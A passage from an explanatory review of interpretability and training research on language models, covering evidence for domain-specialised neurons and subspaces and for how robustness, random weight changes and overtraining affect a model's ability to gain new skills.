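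This is a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, but the network has no part dedicated to either, since every word uses both the direct route and the clean-up units. Plaut also found that lesions of the same type and size had different effects because each removed a different random set of connections, so two unusual patients could differ by chance.

A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on different parts to different degrees. To show that a part serves a whole kind of task and little else, researchers need to test many tasks of each kind.

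### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a known network of regions in the human brain. Formal reasoning, which here covers arithmetic, logic and code, corresponds to the "multiple demand" network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task. The physical tasks include predicting whether an object will float, and the social tasks include inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. Many of the tasks have not been tested with brain imaging, so some of their assignments to networks are educated guesses.

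The models were six instruction-tuned transformers with 24 to 123 billion parameters. To find the MLP neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching. It starts from a pair of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The program runs the model on both prompts and records every neuron's activity, z on the original prompt and z′ on the alternative. It then calculates the slope, meaning how fast the lead of the original answer (101) over the alternative answer (102) changes as the neuron's activity changes. The neuron's score is

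score = (z − z′) × slope

If a neuron's activity is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the alternative, and the slope is 0.4, the score is 0.8. This means the lead would shrink by an estimated 0.8 points if the neuron's activity were 1 instead of 3. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and influences the answer.

One slope calculation covers all the neurons, so the method is fast enough for models with more than a million neurons. But it assumes the effect is linear, whereas Dai and colleagues' attribution method averaged the slope over 20 steps. The faster method can also miss neurons that can replace one another.

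Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all of a task's prompt pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

Next, they tested whether the top neurons for one task (the source) matter for another (the target). While the model worked on the target task, they replaced these neurons' activity with the activity the same neurons had on the target's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

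| Domain (number of tasks) | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language (8) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language tasks lost 20.4 points when the experimenters disturbed language neurons, but only 0.4 when they disturbed neurons from the other domains. Performance in the other domains also fell mainly when the experimenters disturbed those domains' own neurons, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. The pattern held in all six models, although the difference in ablation effects was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

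The headline averages are weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the overlap within domains would be about 11% and the loss of accuracy about 19 points.

The choice of replacement activity also matters. Suppose a neuron helps the model process the prompt "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five equals". Its activity may be the same when "one hundred" becomes "two hundred", so replacing its activity on the first prompt with its activity on the second changes nothing. The neuron would then look irrelevant to arithmetic even if the model could not do the sum without it.

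Han and colleagues avoided this problem in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, by setting neurons to zero. Zeroing language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 elsewhere, so the damage was still selective. But it was much smaller than before, especially for reasoning. Zeroing social neurons lowered scores by only 1.5 points on other social tasks and by 0.6 elsewhere. Either these neurons are a small part of what the model uses for social reasoning, or other components compensate for their loss.

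### Ability and meaning as explanations

The domains might separate simply because their prompts look different. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the overlap analysis with the smallest GPT-2, which handles the language tasks well but cannot do the reasoning tasks. It gave the right answer to both prompts in 77% of the language pairs, but in 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-2 did worse on the reasoning pairs because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts.

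In GPT-2, the overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them, compared with an average of 4.4 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. GPT-2 therefore showed little separation among the three kinds of reasoning, and Han and colleagues conclude that this separation depends on a model being able to do the tasks.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-2 has about 37,000 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% contains only 37, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. Attribution patching also selects neurons that distinguish the two prompts, which makes little sense for a model that answers both the same way. A better comparison would test one of the large models at several points in training to see whether the domains separate as it learns to reason.

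Han and colleagues also tested whether similarity of meaning could explain the overlap. They compared the prompts using four measures, from simple word counts to a network trained to detect sentences with similar meanings. A program then sorted the tasks into four groups, once by neuron overlap and once by each measure of meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, the groups based on neuron overlap scored 0.78 and those based on the best measure of meaning scored 0.39. The program had to produce four groups, so this result does not show that the tasks naturally fall into four.

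In a second analysis that controlled for similarity of meaning, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap. The effect was between 0.38 and 0.47 with the three simpler similarity measures, but only 0.14 with the sentence network. Similarity of meaning may therefore account for much of the overlap, though not all of it.

These measures compare the prompts but don't account for similarities between the answers. The arithmetic tasks all have numerical answers, and attribution patching scores neurons at the last token before the answer, so a neuron that promotes numbers in general could look like a neuron for formal reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template with two worked examples. Putting social and physical questions into the same template, with the same pair of possible answers, would show how much of the separation remains.

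### What an overlap of 12.9% means

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons. (Two sets of 100 that share 23 neurons contain 177 distinct neurons in total, and 23/177 is 13%.) Tasks in different domains share about 6%, far more than the roughly 0.1% that two random sets of this size would share.

The overlap also depends on how many neurons the researchers keep. The accuracy figures in this table are for Qwen2.5-32B and weight each domain equally.

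| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Points lost within domains | Points lost between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Larger sets of neurons include more of what the model needs for a task, so ablating them does more damage to that task but also spreads further into other domains. The overlap ratio falls partly because large sets overlap more by chance. Still, the most influential neurons are fairly specific to a domain, much more so than the many weaker ones.

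"Module" is a strong word for this. In Simon's building, the blocks in the table show how strongly the rooms affect one another. Han and colleagues measured which neurons each task uses, but not how much the neurons for language and reasoning affect one another while the model runs. Neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and they all write to the same residual stream. It is more cautious to say that the model contains partly specialised groups of neurons without sharp boundaries.

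That would still be an interesting result, because the evolutionary accounts gave little reason to expect specialisation in an ordinary transformer. Han and colleagues argue that pressure to save energy cannot be necessary for specialisation, since nothing in a transformer's training penalises active neurons. They suggest instead that specialisation keeps different kinds of computation from interfering with one another, but they did not test this.

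### Formal and functional skills

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished two kinds of skill. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including grammar and word choice. Functional competence is using language for tasks that involve other kinds of thinking, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Language models were then much better at the formal skills, and they suggested that separating the two kinds of skill, as they believe the brain does, might help.

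Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such a separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital. For each task they found a circuit of edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The average circuit contained between 0.7% and 3% of the model's edges.

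The brain's language network responds similarly to grammar and word meaning, although some neuroscientists dispute this. If transformers had a similar network, circuits for formal tasks should overlap strongly with one another and hardly at all with circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 15% between two formal circuits and 11% between a formal and a functional one. Grouping the tasks by circuit overlap also did not separate formal tasks from functional ones.

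Every circuit included all the MLP blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". Leaving out the edges that all the circuits shared lowered the typical overlap only from 11% to 10%, so the backbone does not explain the results.

They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 means that the circuit contributes nothing, circuits for one formal task typically scored 0.11 on another, and circuits for one functional task scored 0.14 on another. When circuits for one type of task were run on the other type, the typical scores were only 0.01 and 0.05. This time the formal tasks formed a separate group. The grouping was clearer when the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or of single numbers in those components' outputs.

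These results show partial separation. Circuits for different formal tasks are more interchangeable than one would expect from their overlap, but a score of 0.11 means that a circuit for one formal task still performs poorly on another. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the models have no unified language network, although formal tasks may share some mechanisms.

Hanna and colleagues' conclusion sounds very different from that of Han and colleagues, but their figures are similar. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14% within domains and 10% between them, almost the same as Hanna and colleagues' 15% and 11%. The match may be a coincidence, since one study counted neurons and the other counted edges, on different tasks and models. But Hanna and colleagues kept enough edges to reproduce most of the model's performance, while Han and colleagues' main results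 cover only the most influential neurons. A model could easily have specialised neurons at the top of the ranking and many shared components below them.

### Borrowing the brain's localiser tests

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a test called a localiser. People read sentences and lists of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences count as the language network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied the same test to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They recorded each number in the residual stream after every layer, for 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked the 1% that most consistently responded more to the sentences.

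Setting these numbers to zero badly damaged performance on tests of grammar and language understanding in all ten models tested, while zeroing an equally large random set had little effect. Zeroing even the top 0.125% made a clear difference. Given "The quick brown fox", one model continued with strings of "fool" after the targeted zeroing, but still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" after random zeroing.

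This is not a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can no longer understand its input, so it fails every task given in words. People with severe aphasia, by contrast, can still do sums on paper.

Hanna and colleagues also suspect that the damage is not specific to language. A test for differences in activity could pick out the few extremely large values in the residual stream, and disturbing those ruins a model's output in general. The localiser partly allows for this by comparing the difference between conditions with the normal variation in each unit's activity. But the repeated "fool" resembles the general collapse that Qin and colleagues produced by masking a few critical units. Zeroing random units of the same size as the language units would help settle the question.

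AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for social-understanding units by comparing stories about someone's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. The reasoning units seemed to have a specific role in only three of ten models, and the social-understanding units in only four of ten.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning and social localisers on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Zeroing the highest-ranked 1% of units did no more harm than zeroing random units. On a mathematics test, zeroing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more harm. On three tests of social understanding, the units for arithmetic mattered more than those for social stories, the opposite of what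 we would expect if the models had a social module.

These failures are weak evidence against modules, because the method may choose the wrong units. A unit can respond strongly to a task without affecting the answer, as Dai and colleagues found when they chose neurons by their activity alone. Attribution patching accounts for a unit's influence on the answer, which may be one reason Han and colleagues found reasoning neurons that the localisers missed. The localiser stimuli were also narrow. Ten stories of each kind are enough to find the social network in a human brain but may not be enough for a transformer.

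### Modules that single neurons do not show

Saha and colleagues argue that searching for specialised neurons can miss modules, because a network may keep two computations in separate subspaces even if every neuron takes part in both. They distinguish three levels of modularity, which a made-up two-neuron network can illustrate. Let a be the signal for task A and b the signal for task B.

| Level | Activity of neuron 1 | Activity of neuron 2 | How to separate the signals |
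|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | a | b | Remove one neuron |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.7a + 0.7b | 0.7a − 0.7b | Rotate the axes by 45 degrees |
| General linear subspaces | a + 0.8b | 0.6b | Stretch or skew the axes |

With rotated subspaces, removing either neuron damages both signals. But the sum of the two neurons' activities depends only on a, and their difference only on b, so an experimenter can remove one signal by removing a direction instead of a neuron. In the last row, the directions for a and b are not at right angles. Rotation preserves angles, so no rotation can place the two signals on separate axes. A general linear map can separate them, because b is neuron 2 divided by 0.6, and a is neuron 1 minus 0.8b.

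Saha and colleagues measured the separation in recurrent networks, which update the same set of units again and again over time. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 simple tasks. The main comparison was between responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. For each level, the researchers looked for one subspace per task, removed each in turn while the network ran, and calculated

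index = smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss

or zero if the result was negative. Suppose removing A's subspace costs 50 points on task A and 5 on B, while removing B's costs 40 points on B and 10 on A. The index is then 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

| Level | Networks with tanh | Networks with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.47 | 0.70 |

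The units in each network applied either tanh or softplus to their input. In the tanh networks, removing single units gave no double dissociation, but removing subspaces gave a clear one. An automated search for a better way to divide up the units raised the index only to 0.08. In the softplus networks, the units themselves were specialised. Softplus activity cannot fall below zero, so this result fits Whittington and Dorrell's argument that such a limit helps give single brain cells readable roles.

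### Ablation and retrieval

Saha and colleagues used ablation only in their tests on recurrent networks. Their abstract also describes subspace ablation in vision and language models, but the experiments on those models tested retrieval. For language, they learned one subspace for grammar and one for meaning, then checked which sentences were closest to a given sentence in each. The closest sentences in the grammar subspace should have the same structure but different words, and those in the meaning subspace should be paraphrases.

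Each subspace's score measures its advantage over the other at its own job, from 0 for no advantage to 1 if the other subspace never finds the right sentence. In one of the language models, the scores for the single closest sentence were 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning when each subspace was just a set of units. A rotation raised them to 0.85 and 0.67, and a general linear map to 0.94 and 0.66, so the rotation achieved nearly all of the improvement.

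Like a linear probe, retrieval shows that information is available in a subspace, but not that the model uses it there. In one of Saha and colleagues' own experiments, ten recurrent networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. In each network, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, and another did almost as well for colour. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

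### Whether a flexible map separates too much

A serious concern for the retrieval tests is that a general linear map can place any two different directions on separate axes, however close together they are. If grammar and meaning can be read from different directions, some map will separate them, whether or not the model processes them separately.

Saha and colleagues compared their learned maps with several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps gave an average index of 0.261, compared with less than 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps learned after shuffling the correct answers. Flexibility alone therefore does not create a double dissociation. But the shuffled control is easy to pass, because shuffling removes the real information that a map could find.

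Pairs of related tasks were a harder test. In one pair, both tasks required the same comparison between stimuli, but only one included a delay. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for related pairs never exceeded 0.052, compared with up to 0.70 for the unrelated pair. In a vision model, the method also correctly did not separate a digit's exact image from its category, since the image determines the category. These results are good evidence that the method does not separate everything.

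None of these controls involved a language model. A useful control would look for separate subspaces for two similar rules of grammar, such as "this book" versus "these books" and "the dog runs" versus "the dogs run". If the map separated these as easily as grammar and meaning, successful retrieval would be weak evidence for modules. A more direct test would remove each subspace in turn while the model writes. The result would be a double dissociation if removing the grammar subspace caused grammatical errors but left the facts correct, and removing the meaning subspace did the reverse.

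Han and colleagues tried something similar with neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, using a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. After they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. After they zeroed the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but reached wrong conclusions. This is only one question, but the same result over thousands of answers would be strong evidence of modularity.

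### Units, thresholds and tasks

The verdicts differ partly because the researchers counted different things as units. Han and colleagues used MLP neurons, while AlKhamissi and colleagues, Jamaa and colleagues, and Saha and colleagues used individual numbers in a layer's output. In a model like LLaMA2, nothing in the architecture makes a single number in the residual stream a natural unit. Failing to find specialised numbers there is therefore poor evidence against modules, and it does not conflict with finding specialised MLP neurons.

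How tasks are grouped matters just as much. Han and colleagues put grammar and word meaning together in the language domain, because the brain's language network handles both. Saha and colleagues looked for a division between grammar and meaning, within that domain. Li and Subramani found that removing the neurons for a single task damaged performance on that task much more than removing another task's neurons did. A transformer may have some specialisation at every scale, from single tasks to broad domains. If so, the four brain networks would be one of several reasonable ways to divide its abilities.

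Researchers could compare these scales fairly by applying all the methods to one model and one set of tasks. They could use half of the tasks in each domain to select MLP neurons, rotated subspaces and general linear subspaces of several sizes, then ablate them and test the model on the other half. Grouping the tasks by brain network, by answer format and at random would show whether the brain's divisions predict the damage better than the other groupings.

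## Evolvability: how easily a trained model takes on new abilities

Damage tests show how well a model works after losing parts, while evolvability concerns how easily it gains new abilities. A system that tolerates change well might seem poorly suited to gaining them. Biologists face the same puzzle in explaining how living things can be robust and still keep producing new forms. A mutation can help a species adapt only if it alters the organism, but most mutations have little visible effect on a robust organism.

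### How robustness can help evolution

In *Robustness and evolvability*, Wagner (2007) studied this puzzle with RNA, a chain of four kinds of building block that folds into a shape. The sequence of blocks is the genotype, the information that offspring inherit, and the folded shape is the phenotype, the resulting trait. Many genotypes share a phenotype. The roughly 17 million possible sequences of 12 blocks fold into only 57 shapes, according to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*.

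Two sequences are neighbours if they differ in one block. Sequences with the same shape often form a connected set, so a lineage can move through them one mutation at a time without changing shape. Biologists call such a set a neutral network (unrelated to neural networks).

For a single sequence, robustness and evolvability conflict. Wagner measured a sequence's robustness by how many of its neighbours share its shape, and its evolvability by how many new shapes occur among its neighbours. A mutation that preserves the shape cannot also produce a new one. Across 75,000 sequences of 30 blocks, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.64.

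The relationship reverses for a shape as a whole, because far more sequences usually fold into a robust shape than into a fragile one. Suppose 1,000 sequences fold into a robust shape and each has 20 new shapes among its neighbours, while 10 sequences fold into a fragile shape and each has 40. Even if nine-tenths of the robust shape's 20,000 new shapes are repeats, 2,000 different ones remain, against at most 400 for the fragile shape. Repeats were much less common in Wagner's data. For 100 sequences with the same shape, typically about 60% of the new shapes among their neighbours were distinct.

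Across 25,000 shapes, the correlation between robustness and evolvability was 0.55. Part of this correlation comes from how Wagner estimated evolvability. Wagner had too many sequences to check them all, so the estimate was the number of new shapes in a sample multiplied by how common the original shape was, and common shapes are also more robust.

Wagner avoided this problem with a simulation that let populations of 500 sequences mutate and removed every sequence that lost the original shape. After ten generations, populations with a common, robust shape could reach 2,118 new shapes within one mutation, while those with a rarer, less robust shape could reach 874. The robust populations lost fewer mutants, so they spread over a wider variety of sequences.

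However, when Wagner mutated sequences at random until they reached a chosen shape, the starting sequence's robustness had almost no effect on how long this took (a correlation of 0.01). The typical search passed through 63 shapes, so the starting point soon stopped mattering.

Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Innovation and robustness in complex regulatory gene networks*, found a similar result in simulated groups of genes that switch one another on and off. Here the genotype is the wiring, or which genes affect which, and the phenotype is the pattern of active genes that the group settles into. Two groups with the same phenotype could have very different wiring, with an average distance above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means completely different.

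More robust wirings had fewer new patterns close to them, with a correlation of −0.55. But most possible patterns appeared only after changes that crossed about half the space of wirings. Ciliberti and colleagues concluded that robustness may hinder innovation in the short term but is necessary for it in the long term, because a lineage has to keep working while its wiring changes. There is also some evidence from living populations. In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008), greater genetic robustness made laboratory populations of a virus better at evolving heat tolerance.

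### Why the kind of robustness matters

Robustness does not always help populations adapt. Whitacre's review, *Degeneracy*, cites simulations in which making more mutations harmless did little to help. In a 2010 paper also titled *Degeneracy*, Whitacre and Axel Bender looked for what else is needed.

Whitacre and Bender simulated 16 proteins that contribute to eight traits. Each protein can serve two traits and divides ten units of work between them. In the redundant version, the proteins form groups of four, and every member of a group serves the same two traits. In the degenerate version, two proteins can share one trait but not both. A mutation disables a protein, and the remaining proteins redistribute their work to cover the loss. They counted a mutation as neutral if fitness stayed within 5% of its original value.

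The search found about 660 neutral genotypes in the degenerate version and 280 in the redundant one. The versions differed much more in the number of new phenotypes one mutation away, with about 1,900 for the degenerate version and 90 for the redundant one. Adding spare proteins made both versions more robust, but only the degenerate version became much more evolvable.

For example, suppose protein A serves traits 1 and 2, B serves 2 and 3, and C serves 3 and 4. If A fails, B can shift work from trait 3 to trait 2, and C can then shift work from trait 4 to trait 3. Spare capacity in one part of the system can therefore compensate for a loss elsewhere. If A's only backups are identical copies, no other protein can help. Losing one copy also has the same effect as losing another, so there are fewer possible outcomes.

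The figure of 1,900 measures variety rather than usefulness. The simulated system starts out meeting every demand of its environment, and mutations can only disable proteins. Each new phenotype therefore falls short of those demands in a different way, although some might be useful in another environment.

### Weights as a genotype

Researchers can apply these ideas to a neural network by treating its weights as the genotype, a change to the weights as a mutation, and the model's behaviour as the phenotype. A neutral network then corresponds to a connected set of weight settings that all produce the same behaviour.

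Machine-learning researchers use "degeneracy" to mean something close to this. They picture every possible weight setting as a point in a landscape whose height is the loss, the model's average error on its training task. The landscape is degenerate if many settings give the same loss. This is a property of whole networks, whereas degeneracy in Edelman and Gally's sense concerns parts within one system. For example, a weight that has no effect makes the landscape degenerate, because it can take any value without changing the loss, but this does not mean that any two parts of the network can do the same job. Biologists use the word in both ways. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* calls the relation between RNA sequences and shapes "extremely degenerate" because so many sequences share a shape.

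A degenerate loss landscape does not guarantee evolvability. If two MLP neurons in the same layer swap places, along with their keys and values, the model's output stays the same. A layer with thousands of neurons has an enormous number of such arrangements, but the same new behaviours lie near each of them. Moving between arrangements therefore doesn't give the model access to any more behaviours, much as Whitacre and Bender found with identical proteins.

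Models with equal loss can also behave differently. Suppose half the training text is chemistry and half is fiction, and a model has a loss of 2.0 on chemistry and 3.0 on fiction. Another weight setting might give 1.8 and 3.2. Both average 2.5, but the second model is better at chemistry. A change to the weights that is neutral for the overall loss can therefore improve the model at one task.

### Random changes that improve a model

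Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, searched for such improvements by adding random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The noise for each weight came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005. Let s(θ) be a model's score on a task when its weights are θ, and let ε be the noise. The solution density for a margin m is

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

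If 30 out of 1,000 noisy variants gain at least 5 points, for example, the density at that margin is 3%.

Density rose with model size at every margin tested. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of variants that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

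These percentages are for a margin of zero, so they include changes that made no difference. A change that only flipped a few answers at random would match or beat the original about half the time. So the percentages are at least as much evidence of robustness to weight changes as of evolvability. The increase at larger margins, such as 5 points, is better evidence that larger models have more improvements near their original weights.

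Gan and Isola also asked whether the same variants did well at everything. They ranked 500 variants on each of seven tasks, including programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order, and calculated

discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings for two tasks

The measure is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose with model size, and Gan and Isola concluded that the improved variants are specialists that gain on some tasks and lose on others.

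Discordance alone is weak evidence for this. A value of 1 means that success on one task does not predict success on another, not that getting better at one makes a variant worse at the other. Chance differences between variants that are about equally good could also produce unrelated rankings. Ranking the same variants again on new questions would help identify true specialists, because their rankings would stay the same.

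Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that continues curves. Without pretraining, random changes produced nothing useful. After pretraining on several types of curve, many changes led to different plausible continuations, some of them better than the original network's. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network already continued straight lines almost perfectly, and its variants differed little. Varied training data may therefore create the many useful variants, although Gan and Isola leave open whether this is the main cause in language models.

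It is surprising that random changes can improve a network with a billion weights. Typically, only about 0.003% (1/√1,000,000,000) of a random change's length lies along any one direction. Almost all of the change is irrelevant to the task, so guessing can succeed only if the irrelevant part does little harm. Gan and Isola suggest that pretraining leaves large models in a broad region where the overall loss changes little, and that relatively few directions control performance on each task. If so, robustness makes random improvement possible, which is the closest parallel here to the biological argument.

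The parallel with Wagner's main result is weaker, because solution density is measured around a single weight setting. Wagner found a positive relationship between robustness and evolvability only when counting the surroundings of all the sequences with the same shape. A closer test would take several weight settings with the same loss and compare the improvements available near each. If the improvements differed, drifting between the settings would bring new abilities within reach.

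### Guessing instead of training

Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, uses random changes for post-training, the stage that adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks or to following instructions. It makes 5,000 randomly altered copies of the model, scores them on 200 training examples, and keeps the best 50, which then vote on the answer to each new question.

They compared it with three standard methods, using about the same amount of training compute. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning that use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. Evolution strategies (ES) makes random changes to the weights in each round, then moves the weights towards the changes that scored best. The table gives accuracy (%) for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

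| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | Harder mathematics | Story order | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0 | 79.8 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 35.3 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 49.0 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 83.2 | 64.6 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| ES | 55.6 | 85.8 | 61.9 | 64.5 | 52.9 |
| ES with voting | 61.9 | 87.9 | 67.7 | 55.0 | 39.8 |
| RandOpt | 58.4 | 87.1 | 68.7 | 56.5 | 42.3 |

RandOpt did better than PPO and GRPO on the three mathematical tasks, but worse than both on chemistry. The comparison favours RandOpt, which answers each question 50 times and takes a vote, while PPO and GRPO answer once. On Countdown, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 85% with RandOpt and between 68% and 71% with three other methods. Adding voting to those methods raised their scores to about 79%, so voting accounts for more than half of RandOpt's lead.

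Gan and Isola transferred much of the benefit to a single model by training it on the 50 variants' answers. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 84.3% on GSM8K. This training uses gradient descent, so guessing alone did not produce the single model.

Some of the gains were also only in formatting. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final answer after a particular marker, and a strict checker rejects a correct answer in the wrong place. When Gan and Isola broke down the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, 19.0 percentage points of improvement came from fixing the format of answers that were already correct, and 12.3 came from solving problems that the original model got wrong. About 60% of the improvement was therefore in presentation. (The breakdown implies that the original model scored only about 56%, so its checker was probably stricter than the one behind the table.)

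Guessing also depends heavily on pretraining. It did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, and it achieved almost nothing with untrained models of any size. Even in large models, the gains levelled off as the number of guesses grew. Gan and Isola leave open whether the method can teach a model dramatically new skills.

### When longer training makes change harder

More pretraining can also make a model harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test and about 2%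 worse on several standard benchmarks. It performed only as well as a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion tokens, but not in a 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion. It also depended on the task. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining kept improving its performance on images, while some of its other abilities got worse.

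To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. For example, if a model's perplexity falls from 30 to 25 to 23 as pretraining continues, but noise adds 2, 4 and 8, the resulting perplexities are 32, 29 and 31, so the model with the most pretraining is no longer the best. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, the number that sets how far the weights move at each step, produced the same pattern. Smaller changes to the weights do less damage, but they may also limit what the model can learn.

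Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this fragility to lowering the learning rate during pretraining. They explain it in terms of sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from a low point.

A valley with one weight shows the connection. Let w be the distance from the bottom, h the sharpness, and η the learning rate. If the loss is ½hw², its slope is hw, and one step of gradient descent gives

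new w = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and ends further away than it began. Gradient descent can therefore settle in this valley only if h is less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sharpness has to be below 20. With a rate of 0.01, it can be as high as 200. Lowering the rate lets the model settle in sharper valleys, where later changes to the weights do more damage. (Language models train with more complicated methods, so this limit may not apply exactly.)

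Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Sharpness increased during pretraining in all five models they tested. In two of them, the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell near the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose quickly once the rate began to fall. From that point, fine-tuning one of the two, SmolLM3-3B, also erased more of its general abilities.

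The timing is good evidence that the learning rate matters, although Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove causation. The final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and those with more pretraining were still more fragile. Longer pretraining may matter for other reasons, or because a longer schedule includes more steps at low learning rates.

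The learning rate during fine-tuning has the opposite effect. In four models with about a billion parameters each, Rofin and colleagues found that a lower rate preserved more of the models' general abilities, even among models that had learned the fine-tuning data equally well. They recommend using the lowest fine-tuning rate that still works well on the new task, and limiting sharpness during pretraining. Most of their fine-tuning experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so these recommendations may need adjusting for larger ones.

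### Whether larger models escape overtraining

Gan and Isola found more improved variants around larger, better models, while Springer and colleagues found that better pretraining could make a model more fragile. Both findings can be true because the two groups measured different effects of adding random noise to weights. Gan and Isola counted the variants that improved at a task and selected the best, whereas Springer and colleagues measured the damage to prediction of general text, with no selection. If nine changes in ten make a model worse and one makes it better, the average effect can be harmful even though there is a good variant to select.

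They also varied different things, model size in one and training length in the other. The two may be connected through the number of training tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model had reached only about 430 after 3 trillion tokens. If this ratio determines when overtraining begins, the larger model would need over 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

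The ratio of training text to parameters could also explain part of Gan and Isola's result. If all the Qwen2.5 models trained on about the same amount of text, the smallest had 64 times as much text per parameter as the largest. There might then be few improvements near the smallest model's weights because it was overtrained for its size, and not just because it was small.

Researchers could test this by pretraining models of several sizes and measuring solution density and average damage at regular intervals, including just before and after the learning rate falls. If density rose with size but fell with training length, both findings would hold. If density depended mainly on text per parameter, size itself would matter less than Gan and Isola's results suggest. Neither group tested whether tangled representations also hinder later learning.

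### Where the comparison with evolution fails

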